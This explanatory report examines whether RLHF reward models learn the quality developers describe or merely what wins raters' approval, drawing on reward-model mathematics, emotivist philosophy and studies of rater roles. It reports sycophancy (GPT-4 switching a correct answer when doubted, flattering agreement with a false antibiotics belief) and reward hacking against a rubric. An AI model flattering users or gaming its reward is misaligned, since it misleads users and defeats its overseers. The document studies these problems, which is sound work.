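# Do reward models learn the quality they are meant to measure, or what wins raters' approval?

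## What is a reward model trained to predict?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. It suits tasks for which nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, such as explaining a diagnosis clearly or calming someone before a speech. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score, which guides the language model's training.

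Developers want a reward model's score to track a property they can name, such as correctness or helpfulness (the "described quality"). But they collect raters' choices, and a rater may choose an answer because it is correct or because it flatters them, agrees with them or sounds confident. It is an open question which of these the score measures.

A user who has had a cold for three days might say they plan to finish some leftover antibiotics because they think antibiotics will kill the virus. But antibiotics act on bacteria, not on the viruses that cause colds. One answer corrects the user plainly. Another praises the user for acting early, agrees that the antibiotics will help and wishes them a quick recovery. A person called a rater then reads both answers and picks one.

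### From choices to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a basic recipe with three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions by imitating good examples. They then collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, used about 33,000 prompts for the second step and 31,000 for the third.

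Developers convey the quality they want measured through the instructions they give raters. For InstructGPT, these included pages of guidance on ranking answers as helpful, truthful and harmless, according to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, a talk on preference data. Raters give much less detail in return. They may mark how strongly they favour an answer (an early scale at the AI company Anthropic had eight points and no tie), but developers usually keep only a record of which answer won, without the strength of the preference or the reason for it.

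The reward model itself is usually a copy of the instruction-following model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the text into a number. To fit that number to choices, developers need a rule that links the two. The standard rule comes from a 1952 statistical model by Bradley and Terry. It gives each item a positive strength, and the chance that a judge picks one item over another is that item's share of their combined strength. An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Reward models use the logarithm of the strength as the score r, which gives

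P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. Suppose the correction about antibiotics scores 2.3 and the warm agreement scores 1.2. The difference is 1.1, and σ(1.1) is about 0.75, so the reward model predicts that a rater will pick the correction about 75% of the time. Adding ten points to both scores wouldn't change the prediction, because it depends only on the difference. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, so their choices don't determine how scores on different prompts relate.

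Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the quantity to minimise is the negative log-likelihood of the choice:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

When the correction scores 1.1 higher than the agreement, a rater who picks the correction adds a loss of about 0.29, and a rater who picks the agreement adds about 1.39. Each choice also pushes on the gap between the scores in proportion to the prediction error. Picking the correction widens the gap with a push of 0.25, and picking the agreement narrows it with a push of 0.75. If three in four raters pick the correction, the pushes cancel and the gap stays at 1.1. If three in four pick the agreement, the gap settles at −1.1. The average loss is the same in both cases, so the formula does not penalize the second outcome more than the first.

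In the literal sense, a reward model learns to predict raters' choices. Lambert calls the consequence an "objective mismatch", because developers train the reward model to classify preferences accurately but care about the quality of the final language model. The reward model's single score also combines helpfulness, honesty, tone and length with the rater's psychology and culture, the interface, and the way the comparison was framed.

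### From a score to a policy

Developers train a language model, called the policy, against the reward model's score. The policy answers a set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. In the basic recipe, the reward model replaces the raters at this stage, and it often scores answers unlike any they compared.

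Because the score is only a proxy, developers hold the policy near its starting point. They do so by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer from the policy π, E is the average over such answers, and π₀ is the starting model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the policy gives an answer and the probability the starting model gives it. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they become more different. The number β is the weight on reward, so a large β lets the policy move further from the starting model to get a high score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) writes the objective this way. Many other papers, and Lambert's book, put β on the penalty instead,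 so a large β keeps the policy close to the starting model. One convention's β is the reciprocal of the other's. Below, β always means the weight on reward.

The policy that solves this problem exactly has a simple form. It gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) · e^(β r(x, y)).

The solution reweights the starting model's probabilities by score. If the starting model is equally likely to give either of two answers and one scores 1.1 higher, then at β = 1 the higher-scoring answer becomes three times as likely as the other (75% against 25%). At β = 2 the ratio is about nine to one. Practical algorithms only approximate this solution, but it shows what the objective favours.

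Developers can also use a reward model without training the language model further. In best-of-N, they sample N answers to a prompt from the starting model, score each one and return the highest-scoring answer. N, like β in training, controls how strongly the score affects the output, and a larger N selects more strongly for high scores. If one answer in ten has a feature that outweighs everything else in the reward model's score, best-of-16 returns an answer with that feature about 81% of the time.

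### Where rewards come from in 2026

The leading companies still use human ratings. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks. Users can also supply the signal. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 2025) describes using thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users.

Developers also use automatic checks. A program compares a mathematical answer with a known solution, or runs tests on code, and returns the reward directly. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends such checks wherever a task allows them, because they cost little to run and give the same score every time, but acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly does not allow them. To score helpfulness, many developers now use an LLM judge, a language model that compares or grades answers,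 often against a written list of criteria called a rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that the judge assesses each criterion separately and the developers combine the results into one number. How well this works depends heavily on how good the judge is.

Current recipes mix these signals. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, combines fixed rules, learned models that output a score, and language models that write evaluations. It describes the learned scorers as efficient and steady but easier for a policy to exploit. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), another such report, uses checkers for logic and code and, where no checker applies, a model that compares each answer with a fixed reference answer. This newer kind of judge also learns from preference pairs, with a loss much like the one above.

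How to interpret a wrong score depends on where the reward comes from. If a unit test passes a broken program, the test is badly written. Shapira and colleagues point out that a learned reward is different because it is supposed to reflect a population's preferences. If it scores the warm agreement about antibiotics above the correction, it may be accurately predicting what raters chose.

### Sycophancy and reward hacking

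Sycophancy means agreeing with or praising the user when correction or criticism is warranted. The warm agreement about antibiotics is one example. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gives another, in which GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020 but apologised and switched to India when the user expressed doubt.

Reward hacking means getting a high score in ways that do not serve the score's purpose. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a policy that was trained against a rubric. Judges who graded by the rubric preferred the trained policy to the starting model, while judges without a rubric preferred the starting model. Training had made the policy better at satisfying the rubric but had lowered the quality that the rubric was meant to capture.

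Reward hacking and sycophancy overlap when a policy earns a higher score by agreeing with the user. A policy can also hack the reward without flattering anyone, by padding its answers with detail that the reward model happens to score highly.

The worry about training on approval goes back at least to 2021, when *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021) compared training to an eight-year-old hiring an adult to run a company and warned of "sycophants" who do whatever pleases the child in the short run. Sharma and colleagues recount that Perez and colleagues took up the hypothesis in 2022, and that early tests by that group and others found language models giving answers that matched users' stated views. Cotra was writing about powerful future systems that pursue approval as a goal. Whether a reward model's scores track quality or approval is a narrower question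 that requires no assumption about goals.

### Three things the score could follow

Warm agreement in an answer tends to make people favour it, somewhat as the word "splendid" tends to evoke favour apart from anything it describes. Philosophers call this tendency in a word emotive meaning. A reward model does not itself approve of anything, but it can learn to detect an answer's tendency to win approval, and a policy can learn to produce answers that have it. The question is which property of an answer the reward model's score follows.

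A reward model could learn the quality the developers described. If they asked for correctness, it would score an answer that corrects the claim that antibiotics work on viruses above one that agrees with it, because the claim is false. Making either answer warmer or cooler in tone would not change the order. Such a model would mispredict exactly the pairs where raters chose the worse answer, and those errors would raise its loss. Good accuracy at predicting choices therefore cannot by itself show that a reward model has learned quality.

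The second candidate is approval, meaning that a rater favours an answer, for whatever reason. Raters who know what antibiotics do will mostly pick the answer that corrects the user. Raters who share the user's misconception may well pick the one that agrees, and the higher score goes to whichever answer most raters choose. Flattery or a confident tone would raise the score to the extent that it sways raters, even when it makes the answer no better in the described quality. We can call such a feature an approval-evoking feature. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimising the loss above produces a model that predicts approval, which matches quality only to the extent that raters' choices do.

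Because real data are limited, a reward model could also learn a third thing, surface features that merely accompanied approval in the training data. Cotra illustrates the problem with invented objects called thneebs. Every thneeb in the training pictures has the same shape and is also red. Asked afterwards to choose between an object of the right shape in another colour and a red object of another shape, a person picks the first, while a neural network will usually pick the second. Both rules fit the training pictures perfectly, so neither can be called an error on the basis of those pictures. Similarly, suppose raters chose careful corrections, and most of those corrections happened to open by thanking the user for the question. A reward model could get a low loss by rewarding the thanks. It would then give a high score to a thankful answer that endorses the antibiotics, even if every rater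 would have rejected it, so its score would track neither quality nor approval.

A reward model need not learn only one of these. Its score could depend on correctness in arithmetic, where raters can check the sum, and on tone in medicine, where many raters can't check the answer. For most pairs of answers, the candidates also lead to the same ranking, because the better answer is the one raters like and has the usual marks of a good answer. The informative pairs are those where the candidates lead to different rankings, such as when one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it.

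Even a mixed pair is informative only once someone has defined the quality the reward model is meant to measure. *GLM-5* lists "emotional intelligence" as a training objective and calls for empathetic, natural answers. It also treats factual correctness as a prerequisite, because a polished answer with errors can mislead. By that description, the correction about antibiotics is still higher in quality than the warm agreement, but a kind correction is also higher in quality than a curt one. A higher score for the kind correction is evidence of approval-learning only if raters were not asked to judge kindness.

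## How does describing a quality differ from evoking approval?

Calling an answer "accurate" gives information about it that someone could check, while calling it "splendid" mainly conveys a favourable attitude, which listeners may come to share. Philosophers worked out this difference in the first half of the twentieth century, while arguing about what "good" means in moral language. The applications to raters and reward models below are this report's own, unless attributed to a named author.

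### Emotive meaning

*The Meaning of Meaning* (Ogden and Richards, 1923), a study of how words relate to thoughts and things, distinguishes using words symbolically, to refer to things, from using them emotively, to express attitudes or stir them in others. In "This is red", the words "is red" connect the thing with other red things. Philosophers had thought that "good", in its ethical use, stood for a unique concept that nobody could analyse. Ogden and Richards suggest that it stands for nothing in this use, but expresses the speaker's attitude and may evoke a similar one in the hearer. They limit this claim to "good" used without a definition. Someone who first defines it as "that of which we approve of approving" does make an assertion when they call a thing good.

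A. J. Ayer, in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), took the same view of moral words in general. On Ayer's account, "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states no more than "You stole that money". The word "wrongly" works like a tone of horror, which is neither true nor false. It expresses a feeling without reporting it, just as people can express boredom by their tone and gestures without asserting that they are bored.

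Ayer also rejected the idea that "good" means "generally approved of", because a person can say without contradiction that some generally approved things are not good. Likewise, a person can say without contradiction that most raters favoured the warm agreement about antibiotics and that it was a bad answer, so "good answer" does not mean "answer that most raters favour". This argument is about meaning and does not show how often most raters favour a worse answer.

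The American philosopher Charles Stevenson developed the theory furthest. In *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), he distinguished using words descriptively, to record and communicate beliefs, from using them dynamically, to vent feelings, create moods or move others to act. A man who tells a neighbour "I am loaded down with work" may be giving news, dropping a hint or asking for sympathy. Because such purposes change from one occasion to the next, Stevenson did not count them as part of a word's meaning.

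Emotive meaning is more stable. Stevenson defined it as a word's tendency, built up through the history of its use, to produce or result from people's feelings. In his example, a man refers to Miss Jones, aged 59, as an "old maid". She takes offence although he intends no insult, because the term still tends to suggest contempt. "Elderly spinster" would have described her equally well with less risk of offence.

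In *Ethics and Language* (1944), Stevenson explained this tendency as a disposition. He compared it to coffee's power to stimulate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* describes. Coffee has this power even though its effect on someone depends on how tired they are, their stomach and their nervous system. Similarly, a word's emotive meaning is its disposition to evoke attitudes in hearers and to be used by speakers to express them. Its descriptive meaning is a disposition of the same general kind, but involves beliefs. Many words have both kinds of meaning. For example, "That was courageous" leads hearers to believe that someone acted despite fear, and also to admire them for it.

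A feature of an answer that evokes approval resembles the hearer's side of emotive meaning, which is a word's tendency to evoke feelings in people who hear it. A warm opening can tend to win approval even if it irritates some raters and leaves others unmoved. A single choice is therefore weak evidence of that tendency, which can become clear over many choices.

The resemblance is limited because emotive meaning depends on linguistic convention, whereas an answer's length or layout can win approval without meaning anything. An answer can also please through what it describes. For example, "The antibiotics will clear up your cold" makes a false factual claim in neutral words, but a user who hoped to hear it may still like it. Removing emotive words from answers would therefore not be enough to separate quality from approval.

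### Keeping the description and changing the feeling, or the reverse

On BBC radio in 1948, the philosopher Bertrand Russell gave this conjugation of an "irregular verb": "I am firm; you are obstinate; he is a pig-headed fool." *Emotive conjugations* (2011) lists further examples, probably from a magazine competition, including "I have reconsidered the matter; you have changed your mind ..." In each example, the three phrases describe roughly the same behaviour, but with decreasing approval.

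However, choosing a more or less approving word usually changes the description at least slightly. "Fool" adds a charge of stupidity, and saying that someone went back on their word implies that they gave it. Ogden and Richards doubted that any two words are alike in all their functions. It is similarly hard to make an answer warmer without changing its content. "You were wise to act early" is warmer than "You acted early", but it also implies that acting early was a sound decision.

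Stevenson used the term "persuasive definition" for changing what a word describes while keeping the feeling attached to it. In one of Stevenson's examples, someone remarks that a friend with little schooling lacks culture. Another person replies that culture, properly understood, means imaginative sensitivity and originality, and that the friend has plenty of both. The reply keeps the praise attached to the word "culture" but applies it to different qualities, in order to redirect admiration. "The words are prizes," Stevenson wrote, and each speaker tries to award them to the qualities they favour.

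A developer could do the same with "helpful". Suppose the rating instructions first define a helpful answer as one that leaves the user better able to deal with their problem, and a later version defines it as one that leaves the user satisfied with the conversation. The instructions still use the same favourable word, but the warm agreement about antibiotics may now count as helpful. A reward model trained on the later ratings could fit the new definition perfectly and still favour the false answer. The fault would then lie in the definition, and measuring how well the reward model follows that definition would not reveal it.

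Stevenson offered two models of a sentence such as "This is good", and they suggest different ways to read a rating instruction. In the first, the sentence means roughly "I approve of this; do so as well". In the second, it means that the thing has certain qualities X, Y and Z, and the word "good" also expresses approval and tends to evoke it. An instruction that only asks raters to pick "the better answer" is close to the first model, because it doesn't name any qualities to look for. Instructions that list accuracy, completeness and clarity specify X, Y and Z.

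### Words that describe and evaluate

The British philosopher R. M. Hare accepted that "good" does more than describe, but he objected to explaining the rest of its meaning by its effects on people's feelings. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), he distinguished the word's descriptive meaning from its evaluative meaning. To call something good is to commend it by some standard. "Good" commends strawberries and cars alike, but the standard differs because people want strawberries to be sweet and cars to be reliable. Someone who knows the speaker's standard also learns facts about the thing being called good. Hare held that telling people what to choose differs from getting them to choose it. A reviewer who recommends a book has commended it even if nobody buys it, and a cover can sell a book without commending it.

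Similarly, raters can fail to approve of a correction that meets the standard in the instructions, yet approve of flattery that meets no standard.

Hare called words such as "good" primarily evaluative, and words with more definite descriptive content secondarily evaluative. Many philosophers now call the second kind "thick", a label that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* traces to Bernard Williams in 1985. Standard examples are "cruel", "kind" and "selfish". Someone who calls an act selfish criticises it and also claims that the agent put their own interests ahead of other people's.

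The description in a thick word may be inseparable from the feeling, which is a problem for any plan to rate only the description. In the best-known argument for this, John McDowell considers what would follow if "cruel" were a neutral description plus an expression of disapproval. Someone with no understanding of why anyone condemns cruelty could then learn the description and apply the word correctly to new cases. McDowell thought this person would fail, because cruel acts have little in common that anyone could state without relying on the idea of cruelty. Some philosophers conclude that the description and the evaluation in a thick word form a single whole. Harcourt and Thomas, whose view appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts*, compare being brutal to being red. Red is a way of being coloured, but nobody can describe it as being coloured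 plus some further feature other than redness.

Defenders of separation can accept that the outsider would fail. A later version of *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that a thick word could have distinct descriptive and evaluative parts and still need both to determine which things it applies to. For instance, "selfish" could apply to acts that put the agent's interests first to a degree that is wrong.

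Willemsen and Reuter, in *Separability and the Effect of Valence* (2020), tested whether people can use a thick word, one that normally both describes and evaluates, and cancel the evaluation. They found that people can do so with positive words but not with negative ones, and after three follow-up studies they attributed the difference to social norms about evaluative language. If the pattern holds generally, it is easier to call a remark honest without praising it than to call it cruel without blaming anyone.

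McDowell's argument also raises a doubt about reward models. If developers ask raters to mark down cruel answers, and no neutral pattern unites those answers, a reward model might learn a pattern that roughly fits the training examples, such as the presence of insults, and then miss a cruel answer written in polite language. But a reward model starts out as a language model trained on human writing, in which people use "cruel" to condemn as well as describe. It may therefore be less of an outsider than the person McDowell imagined. Tests on unfamiliar cases, rather than philosophical argument, can settle which description fits better.

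### "Helpful", "harmless" and "honest"

Developers often ask for answers that are helpful, harmless and honest. The guidance for InstructGPT's raters used a similar list, with "truthful" in place of "honest". These words differ in how much they describe and in how much of that description a rater can check.

"Helpful" describes an answer only in relation to a purpose, much as "a good knife" describes a knife in relation to cutting. Whether an answer helps someone get over a cold without taking useless medicine is a question of fact, and the correction about antibiotics does this better than the agreement. The agreement might do better if the purpose is to feel reassured this evening. When the instructions name no purpose, "helpful" describes almost as little as "good" does, and each rater has to supply a purpose.

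Calling an answer "harmless" involves predicting what will happen if someone acts on it and judging which results count as harm. That judgement has limits. Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that people cannot call just anything an injury, because an injury must involve some impairment. By the same reasoning, there is a clear case for calling an answer harmful if it leads someone to take a drug with side effects and no benefit. Whether an answer harms a user by offending them or withholding unwelcome news depends much more on the rater's standard.

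"Honest" looks like the most descriptive of the three, and *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives it as a borderline case between purely descriptive and partly evaluative words. But it is hard to check, because honesty depends on how a speaker's assertions relate to the speaker's beliefs, and a rater sees only the assertions. People can make false statements in good faith and mislead others with true ones. It is also unclear how to establish what a language model believes. "Truthful" is easier to judge because raters can compare the answer with the facts, but they need to know those facts or have time to look them up. A rater who shares the user's misconception about antibiotics can understand the instruction and still be unable to apply it correctly.

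Descriptive content is therefore necessary for ratings to track a quality, but it is not enough. When the instructions are vague, or a rater cannot check whether a response meets them, the rater still has to choose, and features that merely evoke approval can have more influence on that choice.

### "Helpful" inside an "if" clause

If "helpful" only expressed approval, rating instructions would be hard to make sense of because of the Frege–Geach problem, which Peter Geach raised around 1960, building on Gottlob Frege's work. Someone who says "If insulting others is wrong, I'll stop" has not condemned insults. Yet "wrong" must mean the same there as in "Insulting others is wrong", or a person who accepted both sentences could not conclude that the speaker will stop.

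Rating instructions have the same form, as in the rule "If an answer is helpful, it deserves a high rating". A developer who writes this rule isn't praising any particular answer. A rater who judges that the correction about antibiotics is helpful can then infer that it deserves a high rating, but only if "helpful" means the same in the rule as in the judgement. If the word only expressed approval, the rule would begin "If hurrah for this answer", which gives the rater no condition to test.

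The argument shows that "helpful" must contribute something besides an expression of approval, but not that it contributes the description the developer had in mind. A rater could read the rule as "If I like an answer, it deserves a high rating". That condition makes sense, and the rater can test it by introspection, but it concerns the rater's own approval. What raters do in practice depends on how they understand their role.

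Emotivists, who hold that moral judgements primarily express attitudes, have some replies. Stevenson treated meaning as a disposition, which can persist when nothing triggers it, so "wrong" might keep its emotive meaning inside an "if" clause even though nobody expresses disapproval there. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he left unclear how the dispositions of separate words would combine into the meaning of a whole sentence. Later philosophers tried to work out a logic of attitudes. The encyclopedia's *Supplement to Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* reports that many critics think this confuses real inconsistency with mere incoherence in what a speaker is doing. Other theories let a moral sentence express both a belief and an attitude, so that the belief can explain at least some of the sentence's logical relations to other sentences.

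The contrast between describing and evoking does not depend on how this debate ends. Satris, in *Emotive meaning* (1987), points out that a theory of emotive meaning is different from an emotive theory of ethics. W. D. Ross and R. B. Perry recognised many of the features of language that Stevenson called emotive, but neither was an emotivist. Similarly, one can accept that the word "helpful" has pleasant associations that sway people and still hold that some answers really are more helpful than others.

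### Quality as well-informed approval

A different challenge is that quality might itself be a kind of approval. In "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952), Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act right is to say that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. This observer knows all the non-moral facts and can imagine them vividly, has no personal stake or distorting passions, judges consistently, and is otherwise a normal person. In "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), David Lewis proposed that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which include imagining it as fully as possible. For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it, which recalls Ogden and Richards's phrase about approving of approving.

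If a view like this is right, approval under good conditions makes an answer good. Quality can still differ from the approval raters actually give, because it depends on what they would approve of if they were well informed. A rater who favours the warm agreement out of ignorance would presumably favour the correction if they knew the facts and pictured the results of following the advice.

Reward models learn from raters' actual choices. Suppose 25% of raters pick the correction, but 90% would pick it if they were well informed. Fitting the standard loss to the actual choices gives the correction a score about 1.1 below the agreement's, while fitting it to the informed choices would give the correction a score about 2.2 above the agreement's. Someone who defines quality as informed approval therefore has as much reason to object to the lower score as someone who thinks quality has nothing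 to do with approval.

Information alone may not remove the effect of flattery, since people can enjoy praise they know they do not deserve. Firth's theory deals with this by requiring an observer with no personal stake, which excludes the person being praised. Lewis's theory depends on whether the rater wants to be moved by flattery, and many people who like flattery would rather not be swayed by it.

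Stevenson had rejected a simpler theory of this kind, on which "good" means that most people would approve of a thing if they knew its nature and consequences. He objected that people would still ultimately have to prove a thing good by counting votes, so the definition quietly assumed democratic ideals. He also doubted that people who know the same facts always agree. A sympathetic person and a cold one might learn every consequence of a public relief scheme for the poor and still disagree about whether it was good.

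How much this doubt matters depends on the quality. Two well-informed raters who disagree about whether antibiotics kill cold viruses can't both be right, but there may be no fact that settles whether a correction should open with reassurance. For some qualities, such as being funny, actual approval may be nearly all there is to measure, provided the raters resemble the intended audience.

### Persuasion and manipulation

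Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *After Virtue* (1981) that emotivism, the view that moral language only expresses the speaker's attitudes and influences the hearer's, erases the difference between manipulating people and dealing with them honestly. On MacIntyre's account, influencing someone without manipulating them means offering reasons and letting them judge whether the reasons are good. That requires standards that don't depend on what the speaker wants. If emotivism is true, no such standards exist, and an attempt at influence can be judged only by whether it succeeds.

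Stevenson seems to invite this charge by defining a reason as any factual statement that a speaker thinks likely to change someone's attitude. His colleague Richard Brandt objected with the case of a man who turns against socialised medicine because supporting it would get him thrown out of his favourite club. The prospect of expulsion changes his attitude but has no bearing on whether the policy is good.

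The emotivist can answer in two ways. First, Stevenson distinguished giving reasons, which changes attitudes by changing beliefs, from persuasion, which relies on emotive words, metaphor, repetition or tone of voice. Second, he replied to Brandt that calling a reason irrelevant means it ought not to influence the judgement. That is itself a moral claim, and an emotivist can make it as firmly as anyone else. Stevenson meant his theory to explain how people argue, not to endorse every method that works.

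The reply shows that an emotivist can consistently condemn manipulation, but it is unlikely to satisfy MacIntyre. He wanted a standard that does not rest on anybody's attitudes, and emotivists hold that the condemnation itself expresses an attitude. Stevenson's distinction between reasons and persuasion also does not match the distinction between honest influence and manipulation. The false assurance about antibiotics works through a belief, as reasons do, and a moving appeal on behalf of the poor is persuasion but may deceive nobody.

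Davydov applies MacIntyre's charge directly to reward models in *AI Alignment is missing the most obvious thing*, a short draft that LessWrong did not accept. Davydov argues that training on combined human preferences is a form of emotivism, and that a model built from preferences cannot determine whom an answer should help or by whose standards. The draft offers no measurements of reward models, and its conclusion is too broad. Developers can name a purpose and a standard in their instructions, and some questions, such as whether antibiotics work against a virus, have answers that do not depend on a community's idea of the good life.

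A narrower version of the charge against emotivism applies to the training data, which records the answer a rater chose but not the reason. One rater may pick an answer because its evidence convinced them, and another may pick the same answer because it flattered them. An emotivist can say that the flattery should not have counted, but the standard loss treats the two choices identically.

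## What does a rater's choice between two answers express?

Suppose most raters pick the warm agreement about antibiotics, and the reward model learns to score it above the correction. Whether anyone has made a mistake depends on the raters' job. They may have applied the developers' standard badly, if that was what they were there to do, but if their job was to show the developers what people like, both they and the reward model may have done it perfectly.

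### Three jobs a rater might have

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that developers give raters. Raters can extend the developers' own judgement, supply evidence, or exercise authority. Developers usually don't say which role they have in mind.

On the extension model, raters are meant to choose as the developers would if they had time to read every pair. A rater who chooses differently has made a mistake, and developers who notice it have no reason to let it stand. OpenAI treated InstructGPT's raters this way. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened candidate raters partly by how often the candidates agreed with them, with a soft cut-off at 75%. If developers want false medical beliefs corrected, raters who pick an answer that warmly agrees with such a belief have erred. A reward model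 that predicts those choices has failed too, although the fault began in the ratings. If the developers themselves prefer pleasing answers, neither the raters nor the reward model has failed, and any complaint has to be about the developers.

On the evidence model, raters tell developers something they didn't know, which may be a plain fact such as whether a claim is true. A rater then errs as a witness does, by pointing to a false conclusion. Antibiotics don't kill viruses, so a rater who picks an answer that says they do, because it sounds right, is mistaken, even if every other rater agrees. A reward model that predicts this choice may predict approval well, but it has failed to measure accuracy.

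Raters can also supply evidence about a community's beliefs or preferences, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. Holding a minority view is not an error, but errors can arise when the raters don't resemble the community or misjudge what other people think. If the developers wanted to know what people favour, a reward model that predicts approval measures what they intended.

On the authority model, raters' choices count because of who the raters are. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature" that represents the wider population and whose decisions give developers a reason to act even when the developers disagree. Raters can misread an answer or judge something other than what they were asked, but no outside standard makes their verdict wrong, so a reward model succeeds if it predicts that verdict.

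Raters have no authority to decide that antibiotics kill viruses, but they might have some authority over whether an assistant should correct a belief that a user mentions only in passing. Similarly, who won the 2020 US presidential election is a matter of fact, but Coyne applies the authority model to the question of whether a language model should take a stance on it.

A single pair can therefore raise questions that belong to different roles. Judging whether the drug works requires evidence, while Coyne would leave the warmth of the correction largely to the developers, since it is their product. Yet the rater has to answer both questions with one choice. Coyne recommends collecting separate ratings for separate qualities, with different raters and instructions where the roles differ. Even separate ratings may not be independent, however. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023),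 when answers belonged to a different prompt, raters also reported more errors unrelated to the mismatch, perhaps because a low opinion of the whole answer affected how they judged its parts.

Mixing the roles causes further trouble. InstructGPT's instructions named the qualities to look for but didn't say whose standard raters should use to judge them. Coyne expects that, given such wording, some raters will guess at company policy, some will consult their own views and others will imagine what the public would think. Anthropic's researchers said in 2022 that they let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, but the researchers also ran a chat channel for discussing hard cases, which made the raters' judgments less independent.

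The usual quality checks also assume something about the raters' role. Comparing raters' answers with the developers' own tests how well raters serve as an extension of the developers. Measuring agreement among raters suits extension or factual evidence, but makes little sense if raters are meant to represent a divided public. Even for facts, agreement is a weak check, because raters who share the misconception about antibiotics will agree on the wrong answer.

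Coyne leaves open whether confusing the roles helps explain sycophancy. It could if developers collect choices much as they would collect votes, then treat the resulting scores as evidence of accuracy.

### Earlier statements of the problem

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, made a related complaint about the word "alignment". They compared it to what political theorists call an empty signifier, a term that people with different aims can all support because it has no fixed meaning. Like "culture" in Stevenson's example, "alignment" stays favourable however people define it.

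Kirk and colleagues asked dataset makers to state which qualities they are collecting judgements about and who defines those qualities. The qualities can be as broad as "which answer is better" or as specific as honesty. Under a prescriptive approach, detailed guidelines fix one meaning and disagreement between raters is noise. Under a descriptive approach, raters apply their own meanings, and their disagreement may be what the researchers want to study. The prescriptive approach fits naturally with Coyne's extension model, and the descriptive approach with authority or with evidence about a community. Some qualities hardly need a definition. The paper quotes a Polish dictionary of 1745, whose entry for "horse" reads "Everyone can see what a horse is", and the length of an answer is similarly obvious.

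*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces how researchers came to treat costs, rewards and preferences as one thing in RLHF. Reinforcement learning developed partly from control engineering, where a designer can write down a cost, such as the energy a machine uses, and specify the best outcome. A designer who models human preferences can't specify a best outcome in this way. RLHF still inherits the assumptions that preferences exist, that people can measure all of them as quantities, and that a higher measured reward means better behaviour.

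They also drew on the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between choice, which concerns what a person wants, and preference, which concerns whether one thing is better than another. A rater with a cold might want to hear the warm agreement but still think the correction is better. The click doesn't show whether the rater picked the answer they wanted or the one they thought was better. Lambert and colleagues asked whether paid raters follow their instructions or their own values, but did not test this.

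*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects preferences as the target of alignment. It proposes standards suited to a system's social role, such as general-purpose assistant. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards. Under that proposal, an answer could fall short of the standard even if the user and every rater preferred it.

### Ratings with no settled attitude behind them

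Each role so far requires the rater to have a judgement to report. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people asked the same political questions at different times often gave almost unrelated answers. Many seemed to answer without having an opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for the same behaviour in ratings of AI in their paper *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*.

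The researchers used two datasets of numerical scores rather than choices between answers. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were. The researchers looked for cases where the same person's scores for nearly identical material differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, they found 136 such cases among 683 candidates. That figure overstates how unstable the scores were, because in about half of the cases the answers differed, which could justify different scores. Requiring the same prompt, answer and chatbot left 44 cases, with an average gap of 35 points. The researchers sorted these into four categories.

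| Category | Cases | Example | One rater's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the exchange gives no basis for a view | 25 (57%) | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact: the rater seems careless or confused | 4 (9%) | An answer that only repeats the user's sentence | 91, 50 |
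| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | An answer agreeing with the user's view of people who lead insurrections | 63, 85 |

The neutral answer about Kanye West can look balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater has in mind that day. Another answer that only repeated the user's words got 47 and 1. Repeating the user's words amounts to agreeing with them completely, so the 91 could mean that the rater liked being agreed with. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute it to inattention, which is the simpler explanation because the same rater's other score was so much lower.

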